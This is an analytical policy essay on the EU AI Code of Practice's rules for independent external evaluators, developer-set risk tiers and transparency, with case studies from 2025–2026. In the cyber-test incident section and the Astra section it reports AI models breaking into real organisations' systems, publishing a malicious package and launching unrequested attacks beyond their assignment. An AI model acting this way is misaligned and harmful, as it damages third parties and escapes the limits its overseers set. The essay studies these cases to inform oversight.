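Samwald and colleagues define an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be free from the signatory's control when reaching conclusions or making recommendations. They mention contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies as ways to secure this freedom.

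The signatory must explain in the Model Report why it chose its evaluators, or how it met the conditions for having none. It must also describe the access and resources it gave them, or arrange for them to send this information directly to the AI Office. Direct reporting is the better check because evaluators know best whether they had enough time, but the signatory decides which option to use. The report must also describe whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision to release the model, though the Code does not require the signatory to follow their advice.

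ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November 2026 that the AI Act requires the use of external experts to test a very capable model. Her statement goes further than the Act's wording, which also allows internal testing. It is roughly accurate for signatories that rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and it suggests the Commission may expect outside testing from other providers as well. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office's first formal requests for information, in August 2026, also covered external evaluations.

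### Testing after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the signatory to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to it, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The evaluators must be able to test the most capable version on sale and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and to read both versions' chains of thought where these exist. The signatory can provide access through an online interface, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the model's parameters. "Free" most naturally means without charge, which matters to university researchers who could not pay for thousands of runs.

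The signatory can privately approach the testers it prefers before release, but after release it must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications, so outsiders can apply.

The rule on evaluators' data is looser after release than before it. The signatory may access, store and analyse the evaluators' results, but only to assess and mitigate systemic risk. It may not train its models on the evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission.

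Measure 3.5 also bars legal or technical retaliation, such as a lawsuit or a suspended account, because of the evaluators' tests or published findings. Evaluators keep this protection if they do not intentionally:

- disrupt the model's availability
- misuse confidential user data
- endanger public safety
- use their findings to threaten anyone

They must also follow the company's public vulnerability disclosure procedure. Under that procedure, the company may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk.

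Speakers at the October 2024 workshop had called for legal and technical protections of this kind, known as safe harbours. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models without them risk losing access or facing legal threats. The Code's safe harbour is narrower than what the speakers called for because, on its most natural reading, it protects only evaluators whom the company has admitted under Measure 3.5. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw through an ordinary customer account may have no protection, and evaluators who test a model before release depend on their contracts for it.

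### Eight weeks on the calendar

A public call open for 20 business days, followed by 20 business days of testing, takes eight weeks. That does not include time to review applications, negotiate contracts, run background checks or act on the results.

Anthropic published system cards (public reports on a model's testing and safeguards) for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. A company that releases models at that pace would spend roughly the whole time between releases finding evaluators and completing the tests if it started looking only after a model was finished.

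Companies can avoid much of this delay. The search for evaluators must be early, so a company can run it while the model is still in training. It can also sign standing agreements with evaluators that cover several models, which removes the first four weeks for later releases. Testing can overlap with training if evaluators receive early versions, but someone must then check that the results still hold for the final model.

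The public waits longer. If evaluators start on release day, test for 20 business days and then wait the full 30 business days to publish, the results come out ten weeks after release. By then the company may have released a newer model. The 30-business-day limit is still better than a contract that lets the company block publication indefinitely, and a company can clear findings much faster.

### What companies reported in 2025

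Five of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison had reported some external testing. The entries for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud read "Not Mentioned". The comparison drew heavily on the companies' own answers to a survey.

| Developer and model | External testers | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access before release | Testers' freedom to publish |
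|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Early snapshots | Not stated | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Helpful-only or base model | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 | Company approval for tests before release, none for independent tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Safety filters disabled | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 | Not stated |
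| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | Helpful-only or base model | Over 5 weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Helpful-only or base model | Not stated | No approval needed after release |

OpenAI's longest period of access comes to 11 to 15 business days, less than the 20 in Appendix 3.4. Its testers may still have had enough time, because they could have designed their tests before the access began. Google DeepMind's range includes 20 days, and xAI's is longer. None of the five companies reported giving outsiders a model's activations or gradients, so their testers would have struggled to use techniques that adjust a model's activations to counter test awareness.

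The developers also differed in how they treated testers' data. Google DeepMind and xAI reported that they did not log or keep inputs and outputs, and Anthropic used settings that prevented storage. OpenAI offered not to retain data on request, where technically feasible. Under Appendix 3.5, by contrast, the company needs the evaluator's permission before it stores anything, so a company that keeps data by default would have to obtain that permission in its contracts.

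Google DeepMind chose testers for their expertise and let them choose their own methods, but its internal experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. It is doubtful that evaluators are free from a company's control "in reaching conclusions" if the company decides how serious their findings are. OpenAI and its evaluators agreed on excerpts for the system card, and OpenAI had the final say. The definition of independence does not forbid this, because a company can edit its own document without changing the conclusions the evaluator publishes elsewhere. METR, for instance, published its full report on GPT-5.

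### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work on these terms (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The aim is to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own.

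Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it cannot block METR's conclusions about the company's risks, incidents or conduct, though it may insist on removing narrowly specified details. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted details.

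METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

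The Code defines independence by control over evaluators' conclusions, not by publication, so a lowest-tier evaluator could still count as independent. But if Anthropic also relied on that evaluator to meet the duty to provide access after release, the evaluator's terms would conflict with the 30-day limit. Reviewing a chapter of a risk report would not satisfy Appendix 3.5, which requires evaluators to evaluate the model.

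OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

These arrangements address a weakness METR had encountered in June, when its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol rested partly on OpenAI's own figures. The chapter requires access to the model and relevant information, but does not mention offices, internal messages or interviews with staff. Embedded evaluators can therefore see more than the Code guarantees. Their access is also less secure than the access the Code requires, because the company granted it voluntarily and can presumably end it.

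### Government institutes and paid contractors

A government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute fits the Code's definition of independence fairly well because it does not depend on AI companies for money or management. It does need them to provide models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access. But if needing access counted as operational dependence, no outside tester of an unreleased model could qualify, and Appendix 3.5 would be impossible to fulfil. Operational dependence must therefore mean something narrower, such as being unable to function without the company.

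The definition also covers only ties to the signatory. Z.ai's tester, which belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, would meet the definition if it did not depend on Z.ai, even if the ministry wanted the country's AI companies to succeed. The same concern arises wherever a government both tests AI companies and hopes to attract their investment.

Paid contractors are harder to classify. Google DeepMind pays its external evaluators for their time, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state legislator, has pointed out that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But a fee does not necessarily make an evaluator dependent on the company. A firm that earns 3% of its income from a signatory could survive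 losing the contract, while one that earns 60% probably could not. The Code sets no cutoff between the two.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists other ties that can compromise an assessor, such as shares in the company, bonuses linked to its results, and the prospect of a job there. It compares the risk to the case of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. It recommends Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as a better model, since an inspector with many member firms depends less on any one of them. The first TÜV grew out of an association that over 20 entrepreneurs founded after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865.

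Paying evaluators from a common fund would reduce their conflict of interest more than any disclosure rule, but the Code does not create such a fund. Until one exists, the AI Office's best evidence of a conflict will be the contract between the signatory and the evaluator. The Office could ask what share of the evaluator's income comes from the signatory, what equity the evaluator's staff hold in it, and whether payment depends on the result. Anthropic's criteria already rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess.

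### The halt of external cyber tests

In July 2026 Anthropic found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and identified six such runs in three separate incidents. All three incidents involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation partner, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

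The tests were capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

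Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that external tests had resumed under new conditions. By default, partners now run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and check this before each evaluation. They should have the model try to escape under close supervision beforehand, check that the challenge is solvable, and state what is in and out of scope. A monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic and end the run if the model breaches the limits.

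Pausing the tests did not by itself breach the Code, because Appendix 3.5 only requires external evaluation before a model reaches the market. But the appendix has no exception for periods when testing is unsafe. If Anthropic had wanted to release a more capable model during the pause without completed outside cyber tests, it could not easily have used the exception for companies that search for evaluators and fail to find them, because it already had evaluators. The safer reading is that a company that halts testing must also delay the release. This gives the company a commercial reason to repair its tests quickly, and perhaps to resume them too soon.

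The incidents also show a conflict between protecting testers' data and catching a model that escapes. Anthropic admitted that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It later searched its 141,006 runs for break-ins, which a company cannot do for outside tests if it stores no data from them. Appendix 3.5 allows a compromise if the evaluator consents. The company could monitor for escapes in real time without keeping the test questions, or the evaluator could run the monitor itself, as Anthropic's new conditions require.

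It is also unclear how far tests like these count as external, since Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular supplied the environment. Under Appendix 3.5, independent evaluators must "conduct" the evaluations, so a company that rents an outsider's test environment but runs the tests itself would not meet the requirement.

Neither internal nor external evaluators noticed the problem for about three months. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it has since added a deliberately misconfigured challenge with no legitimate solution. Government testers had a similar failure. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately let it use. External evaluation provides another chance to find faults, but it also adds test environments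 from which a capable model can escape.

### Can a company fail to find anyone?

The exception for a failed search is the easiest way to avoid the requirement in Appendix 3.5, because it applies whenever a signatory fails to appoint evaluators, even if qualified ones exist. A company could offer two weeks of access, low pay and a strict confidentiality agreement, then report that nobody suitable had accepted. The AI Office would normally learn of this from the Model Report, which it may receive only on the day of release.

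Several conditions limit the abuse. The signatory has to search early, notify the evaluators it finds, and justify the outcome in the Model Report. It also owes evaluators adequate time and resources, so an offer without them is hard to describe as a real attempt to appoint anyone. The AI Office could check the signatory's claim by asking the evaluators what terms they were offered. A large developer would also struggle to explain why it found no one for cyber offence or biological weapons when OpenAI found nine organisations for GPT-5.

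The exception is more plausible for harmful manipulation. Those nine organisations covered subjects including biology, cyberattacks, sabotage, deceptive behaviour and jailbreaks, but the institute listed none of them as testing large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. A company that publishes a call for evaluators of that risk may find few candidates.

To estimate how serious the general shortage is, suppose ten providers, the middle of the range the drafters assumed, each release three models a year that do not qualify for the exemption. If one outside team spends 20 business days per model on each of the four fixed risks, the total is 10 × 3 × 4 × 20 = 2,400 team-days a year. At 220 working days per team, that is about 11 teams working full time. With 15 providers, it is about 16.

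| Providers | Team-days a year | Full-time teams |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,200 | 5 to 6 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 11 |
| 15 | 3,600 | 16 to 17 |

This is a minimum, since teams also need time to build new tests, uplift studies take longer, and several companies may want testers in the same month. Even so, the field could reach this number with modest investment. According to the European Commission, over 70 organisations attended an AI Office workshop on evaluation in December 2024, though attendance does not show that an organisation could test a frontier model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the capacity for rigorous external evaluation is concentrated in a few well-resourced organisations.

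Concentration among evaluators may be a bigger problem than their total number. Apollo Research and METR each work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in one evaluator's methods could affect several companies' models. Adding evaluators also cannot fix weak methods. Anka Reuel, one of the chapter's vice-chairs, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results become less accurate as systems grow more complex.

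### Secrets and safeguards

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit outsiders' access, since a stolen copy of a helpful-only model, for instance, could do great harm. The chapter addresses this with background checks, security protocols and secure forms of access, which are also normal precautions for employees. An evaluator can study a model on the company's premises without taking a copy away.

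Commercial secrets are harder to handle because the same fact can be valuable to a competitor and necessary for judging a risk. Reuters reports that this overlap has caused disputes and redactions, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Under the Code, evaluators who get access agree to protect confidential information, so some of what they learn will never reach the public.

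The regulator should see more. Signatories must include evaluators' available reports in the Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations permit, so a strict agreement could keep a report out. They must also include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, which makes it harder to hide a bad result behind such an agreement. The AI Office has its own confidentiality duties under Article 78 of the Act, so a company that reasonably keeps a finding from rivals has little reason to keep it from the Office.

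### The AI Office's workshop

The AI Office has begun to address the gaps in the definition of an independent evaluator. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, provisionally on 15 July, about how qualified and independent signatories' external evaluators should be. The Commission chose participants for their experience in evaluating general-purpose AI models or their published work on governing evaluations. The workshop did not cover the experts whom the Commission may appoint to run its own evaluations.

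The workshop produced a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The report does not amend Appendix 3.5 or bind signatories, but it can influence them if the AI Office adopts its contents as guidance. In the chapter's recitals, signatories recognise that the text must be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. For example, a limit on how much income an evaluator may earn from one signatory could take effect this way without a new Code.

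In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. That month, California adopted laws that set standards for verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a further workshop, the AI Office asks for experts on embedded evaluations, a form of access that Appendix 3.5 does not mention.

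## Risk thresholds set by developers, and the case that the chapter asks too little

A signatory evaluates its model to find out what the model can do, and Commitment 4 covers how the signatory uses the results. Before release, the signatory must decide whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. Much of the criticism that the chapter is too weak starts with signatories setting their own criteria.

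### From a score to a decision

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must describe and justify in its Framework how it will judge each risk. It does this mainly with systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of risk defined by what a model can do. The signatory may also include propensities, risk estimates or other metrics in the definition. A tier for cyber offence might begin where a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Signatories must use tiers for the four fixed risks, but may use different criteria for any other risk if tiers would not be suitable.

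At least one risk tier must be higher than the model has reached. Otherwise a signatory could put its model in the top tier, and no later gain in ability would move it into a new one. The signatory must also justify how its criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The overall risk matters because risks can combine, so a model that falls just short of the threshold for both hacking and evading oversight may be more dangerous than either result alone would indicate.

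The signatory then applies its criteria with a safety margin, which must allow for the chance that the model improves after the test, that the test understated its abilities, and that users get around the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins at a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and a model scores 38%. Outsiders have typically got 6 points more out of the company's earlier models than its own staff did, and the company expects better tools to add 8 points before its next report. Adding both to the score gives 52%, so the company should treat the model as having reached the tier. The chapter says only that the margin must be "appropriate", so a company that allowed 5 points on the same evidence could put the model at 43% and apply the safeguards of the tier below.

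Under Measure 4.2, a signatory uses this judgement to decide whether to continue developing, selling or using the model. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that they soon will be, it must deal with them before proceeding. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) summarises this as a requirement to restrict or refrain from deployment and to reassess the model after adding safeguards. The measure's wording is slightly softer, because it requires a signatory to withhold, restrict or recall a model only "as necessary". A company that believes a new filter would solve the problem can add it, repeat the assessment and release the model.

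The Framework estimates when the company will pass the highest tier it has reached so far. These estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and signatories may base them on forecasts made with other providers. In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce worked on these forecasts and on harmful manipulation. Measure 4.1 is hard to apply to manipulation because signatories must define a measurable tier for it, and a shift in the beliefs of a large population is much harder to test than a successful break-in. A shared approach would make companies' tiers easier to compare, but it could also make a weak tier the norm.

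### What the AI Office sees

The AI Office checks these decisions mainly through the Model Report. The report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins. It must also contain all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and describe the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and how the tests were run. Where applicable, the signatory compares the scores with human baselines, which are people's scores on the same test. A score of 60% on a virology test is more worrying if trained virologists score 25% than if they score 90%.

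The signatory also provides at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random runs would include at least one case of cheating only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5). The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance, and it can ask for more than five. The signatory must also include any particular run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but the signatory decides which runs those are.

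The report also describes in general terms how the signatory intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. The public is entitled to much less information than the report contains.

| Material | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text within five business days of confirmation | A summary if "necessary", none if all the signatory's models are similarly safe or safer |
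| Model Report | Full text by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim version | A summary if "necessary", none for a similarly safe or safer model |
| Samples from evaluations | At least five per relevant evaluation, more on request | No requirement |
| Detailed evaluation records | On request, for at least ten years after release | No requirement |

The only redactions a signatory may make in the AI Office's copy of the Model Report are those that national security laws require.

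### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's policy used to contain a promise much like Measure 4.2. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". The company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

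Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a company that stopped alone might fall behind, which would be bad for safety. Anthropic now presents some protections, such as a demanding level of security against theft, as recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

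Anthropic has signed the Code, so it is still committed to Measure 4.2. The measure has no exception for competition, so a rival's progress would not entitle Anthropic to continue with a model whose risks it judged unacceptable. Its argument about acting alone is also weaker here than elsewhere, because OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon accepted the same measure when they signed. The argument still has some force because Meta refused to sign.

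The weak point is the judgement of what is acceptable. A company could try to build competition into its criteria by arguing that a pause would let a less careful rival take the lead, but the wording of Measure 4.1 is against this. The measure concerns risks "stemming from the model", and harm a rival's model might cause does not stem from the signatory's own. A company may consider what attackers can already do with existing tools, since the chapter's definitions of the weapons and cyber risks include significantly lowering the barriers to an attack. But this only helps to measure how much danger the model adds, and doesn't excuse a danger the company has already found unacceptable.

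GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic compensated for the changes by introducing Risk Reports, which assess its overall risk, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. According to Anthropic, version 3.2, in April 2026, also authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request external review of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These steps make the company's reasoning easier to examine, but a report does not stop a release. The Code now contains a firmer rule on stopping than Anthropic's policy does. However, Anthropic could presumably withdraw its signature, and would then be bound only by the Act.

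### OpenAI releases a model it rates Critical

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own policy. It began releasing the model two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

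The chapter does not forbid such a release. A signatory whose model reaches a tier must apply the safeguards that its Framework prescribes for that tier, and may release the model if it then finds the risks acceptable. OpenAI's conduct in August also resembled what Measure 4.2 requires when a company foresees a problem. According to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls.

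One part of Measure 4.1 does require something new from OpenAI. If the Framework it gives the AI Office uses the same tiers as its own policy, Astra has reached the top tier for cyber offence, leaving none unreached. OpenAI would have to define a higher tier and outline the safeguards for it before it could properly apply its criteria to Astra. Companies may find this difficult, since they usually reserve the top tier for the worst capability they can describe. But it is useful, because a company whose model has reached the top tier has no advance plan for its next model.

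The decision also depends on more than the refusals in the public version. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute reported on pre-release tests of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests or outputs) switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests do not show how often the public version would do this, but they do show that the model may attack without being asked. That is a loss-of-control risk as well as a cyber risk, and refusing customers' requests does not prevent it. The Model Report should therefore explain what prevents such attacks, particularly for testers who have the full capabilities.

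Without the Model Report, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met Measure 4.2. They can see that the company rated the model Critical and limited access to it, but the chapter does not entitle them to see the full argument that this was enough.

### Who should decide what is acceptable

ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* makes the most direct case against Commitment 4. ALLAI is a Dutch responsible-AI organisation whose president, Catelijne Muller, took part in drafting the Code as a selected expert. It considers all systemic risks inherently unacceptable and objects to letting commercial actors decide otherwise. It sees no reason except profit to release a model with a demonstrated ability to ease the development of weapons of mass destruction or enable large-scale cyberattacks. Because the chapter allows such releases, ALLAI wants companies to show what public benefit justifies them.

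The rest of the chapter strengthens this argument, because a signatory chooses the tiers, runs most of the tests, sets the safety margin and judges the result. A company with lenient tiers could complete every step and still release a dangerous model. Competition gives it a reason to be lenient, and Anthropic's rewrite shows that even a company known for caution may relax a promise for that reason. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, adds that the AI Office need not receive the full report until the day of release, when it may be too late to act, and proposes that companies send interim reports earlier.

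The first part of ALLAI's case, that no systemic risk is acceptable, conflicts with the Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and lets them sell models that pose such risks. A model's abilities also differ from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Cyber skills can help defenders find and repair flaws, so a company can have reasons other than profit to release a model like Astra to a restricted group. ALLAI's request for evidence of public benefit is reasonable, but the chapter neither requires companies to weigh benefits nor forbids it.

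The objection to companies making the decision is harder to answer. The chairs' statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, concentrates on strengthening the regulator and does not directly defend self-set tiers. The chairs wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and a foresight unit, because at the time it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments at the frontier. They also asked for regular reviews of the chapter, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. Their approach relies on the AI Office being able to recognise bad thresholds when companies submit them.

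The AI Office has some grounds for objecting to a signatory's risk tiers. The tiers must be "appropriate", the Framework must be state of the art, and the signatory has to justify its choices. The AI Office also receives every signatory's Framework, so it can ask a company why its threshold for biological weapons is much higher than everyone else's. That comparison is practical with 5 to 15 providers, but it would not work if all of them relaxed their tiers together. Paul, Weiss suggests that the Commission may hope for a "market-led consensus" on what Frameworks should contain, which would leave the standard close to what the companies find convenient.

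There is a reasonable case against writing thresholds into the Code. In March 2025, eight of the politicians who had negotiated the Act complained about the third draft in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025). They cited EU case law under which only the legislature may adopt the essential rules of a subject. How much danger from AI society should tolerate is arguably such a rule, and the independent experts drafting a voluntary code had no mandate to decide it. But the same principle counts even more strongly against letting companies decide. Common limits would belong in the Act itself, and until lawmakers add them, the objection that the chapter asks too little still holds.

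*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) understates the problem by listing "unacceptable risk thresholds" and quantitative indicators among the Code's requirements, when the final text requires neither. ALLAI welcomed the removal of the unacceptable threshold, because earlier drafts recommended intervention only if a model was heading for that threshold and no effective safeguards existed. *Global AI Governance Overview* is right, however, that the Code gives companies too little guidance on turning its requirements into a working system. Two companies could follow Measure 4.1 carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

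The chairs also wanted better protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal that a company has moved a threshold to suit a model. Torchio and Goodgeri criticise the final Code for removing such protections. Measure 8.3 still mentions not retaliating against staff who inform the authorities, but only as an example of a healthy risk culture that a company may point to, which is weaker than a separate commitment. The chairs recommended that the AI Office open a dedicated reporting channel that accepts anonymous disclosures.

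### Risks to fundamental rights

The eight negotiators mainly objected that the third draft had made the assessment of many risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary". They included Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who represented the EU's governments. The negotiators thought the drafters had confused the conditions that bring a model under the stricter rules with the risks its provider must then assess. A model comes under those rules because of its capabilities or reach, but they argued that its provider must then assess every systemic risk, including discrimination and election manipulation, without a further test of severity. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticized the draft for making privacy an optional risk and leaving out the environment.

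The final chapter partly addressed these complaints. It has no optional list, and it requires signatories to draw on examples including privacy, non-discrimination, freedom of expression and the environment when they look for risks. ALLAI and the European Policy Centre's researchers welcomed the change. Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chair the Parliament's working group on the Act, said the Code struck a balance between industry and civil society, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

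Signatories still decide which of these risks count as systemic. If a model gives biased advice about job applicants, for example, a signatory could conclude that the risk is not "specific to high-impact capabilities", because older and weaker models have the same fault, and drop it. The chapter would then not require the signatory to run state-of-the-art evaluations for bias, define tiers or bring in outside testers. A model's ability to identify anonymous critics of a government from scattered posts would be harder to dismiss, because it may depend on the most advanced capabilities.

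*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the Code's categories for barely mentioning fundamental rights outside harmful manipulation. That is accurate for the four fixed risks, but elsewhere the chapter lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, along with capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious" infringements of fundamental rights. Torchio and Goodgeri want a future version to add types of rights risk, such as discrimination.

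The chairs' answer to the negotiators is in their statement, which asked the Commission to make clear that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The Act's definition supports the chairs, because Article 3(65) begins with "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The negotiators' letter quotes only the later words of the definition, which mention fundamental rights. The negotiators have a better argument in Recital 110, which lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks to consider, but a recital cannot override the definition.

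"Specific to" need not mean "found only in", however. A more capable model that employers trust to make whole decisions could spread an existing bias much further than a chatbot could, and the AI Office could reasonably expect a signatory to consider this. The signatory must describe in the Model Report how it identified risks, so the AI Office can see why it excluded one. It must also report serious incidents that infringe EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. The objection still holds in part, because no risk to fundamental rights outside manipulation is certain to be tested, and incidents are reported only after someone has been harmed.

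### What the public is allowed to see

Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Torchio and Goodgeri say that providers will have to publish summaries, but this overstates the requirement, because a company that thinks publication unnecessary can initially publish nothing.

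Benifei, McNamara and three other members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed weaker risk assessment provisions and the last-minute removal of public transparency elements. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes their complaint that Parliament was not consulted, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. Benifei also said that the companies had no excuse not to uphold the Code because they had obtained "important concessions". ALLAI welcomed the duty to publish but doubted that summaries and redacted reports would give the public much information.

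There are good reasons to keep some material confidential, since a full account of how testers drew out a model's knowledge of toxins could help an attacker, and the AI Office gets that account anyway. But this does not explain why companies should have to publish a summary only when necessary, because the measure already lets them remove dangerous details and trade secrets. The chairs' statement does not address this.

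Outsiders can produce some evidence themselves. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, which grades models and providers on the Code's four fixed risks. Its developers run existing safety benchmarks in their original form, then reworded to keep the same intent, and then in more complex scenarios where the model acts as an agent. They designed the dashboard so that people without technical training could inspect the evidence behind a rating. An index like this can show that a model's refusals fail when a request is reworded, but not what thresholds a company set, what safety margin it allowed or what results it got from a version without safeguards.

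The AI Office could fix much of this through guidance, without a new Code. It could say that a summary is normally necessary for any model that has reached a new risk tier, because other companies and independent researchers need to know about the new danger to assess it. Astra would be an obvious model to start with.

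## Who signed, who refused, and the case that the chapter asks too much

Critics such as ALLAI thought the Code was too lenient on AI companies. Several of the companies thought it required too much of them, and Meta refused to sign it.

### The list

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The evaluation clauses cover only models with systemic risk, so they matter little to most signatories. CSET's four examples of models above the compute threshold came from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, so at least four signatories make such models. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral are the most likely additions because they also train large general-purpose models. They would bring the total to seven, within the 5 to 15 providers that the drafters assumed.

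| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code and has made a model on CSET's list | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Signed the whole Code and may make a model with systemic risk | Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI |
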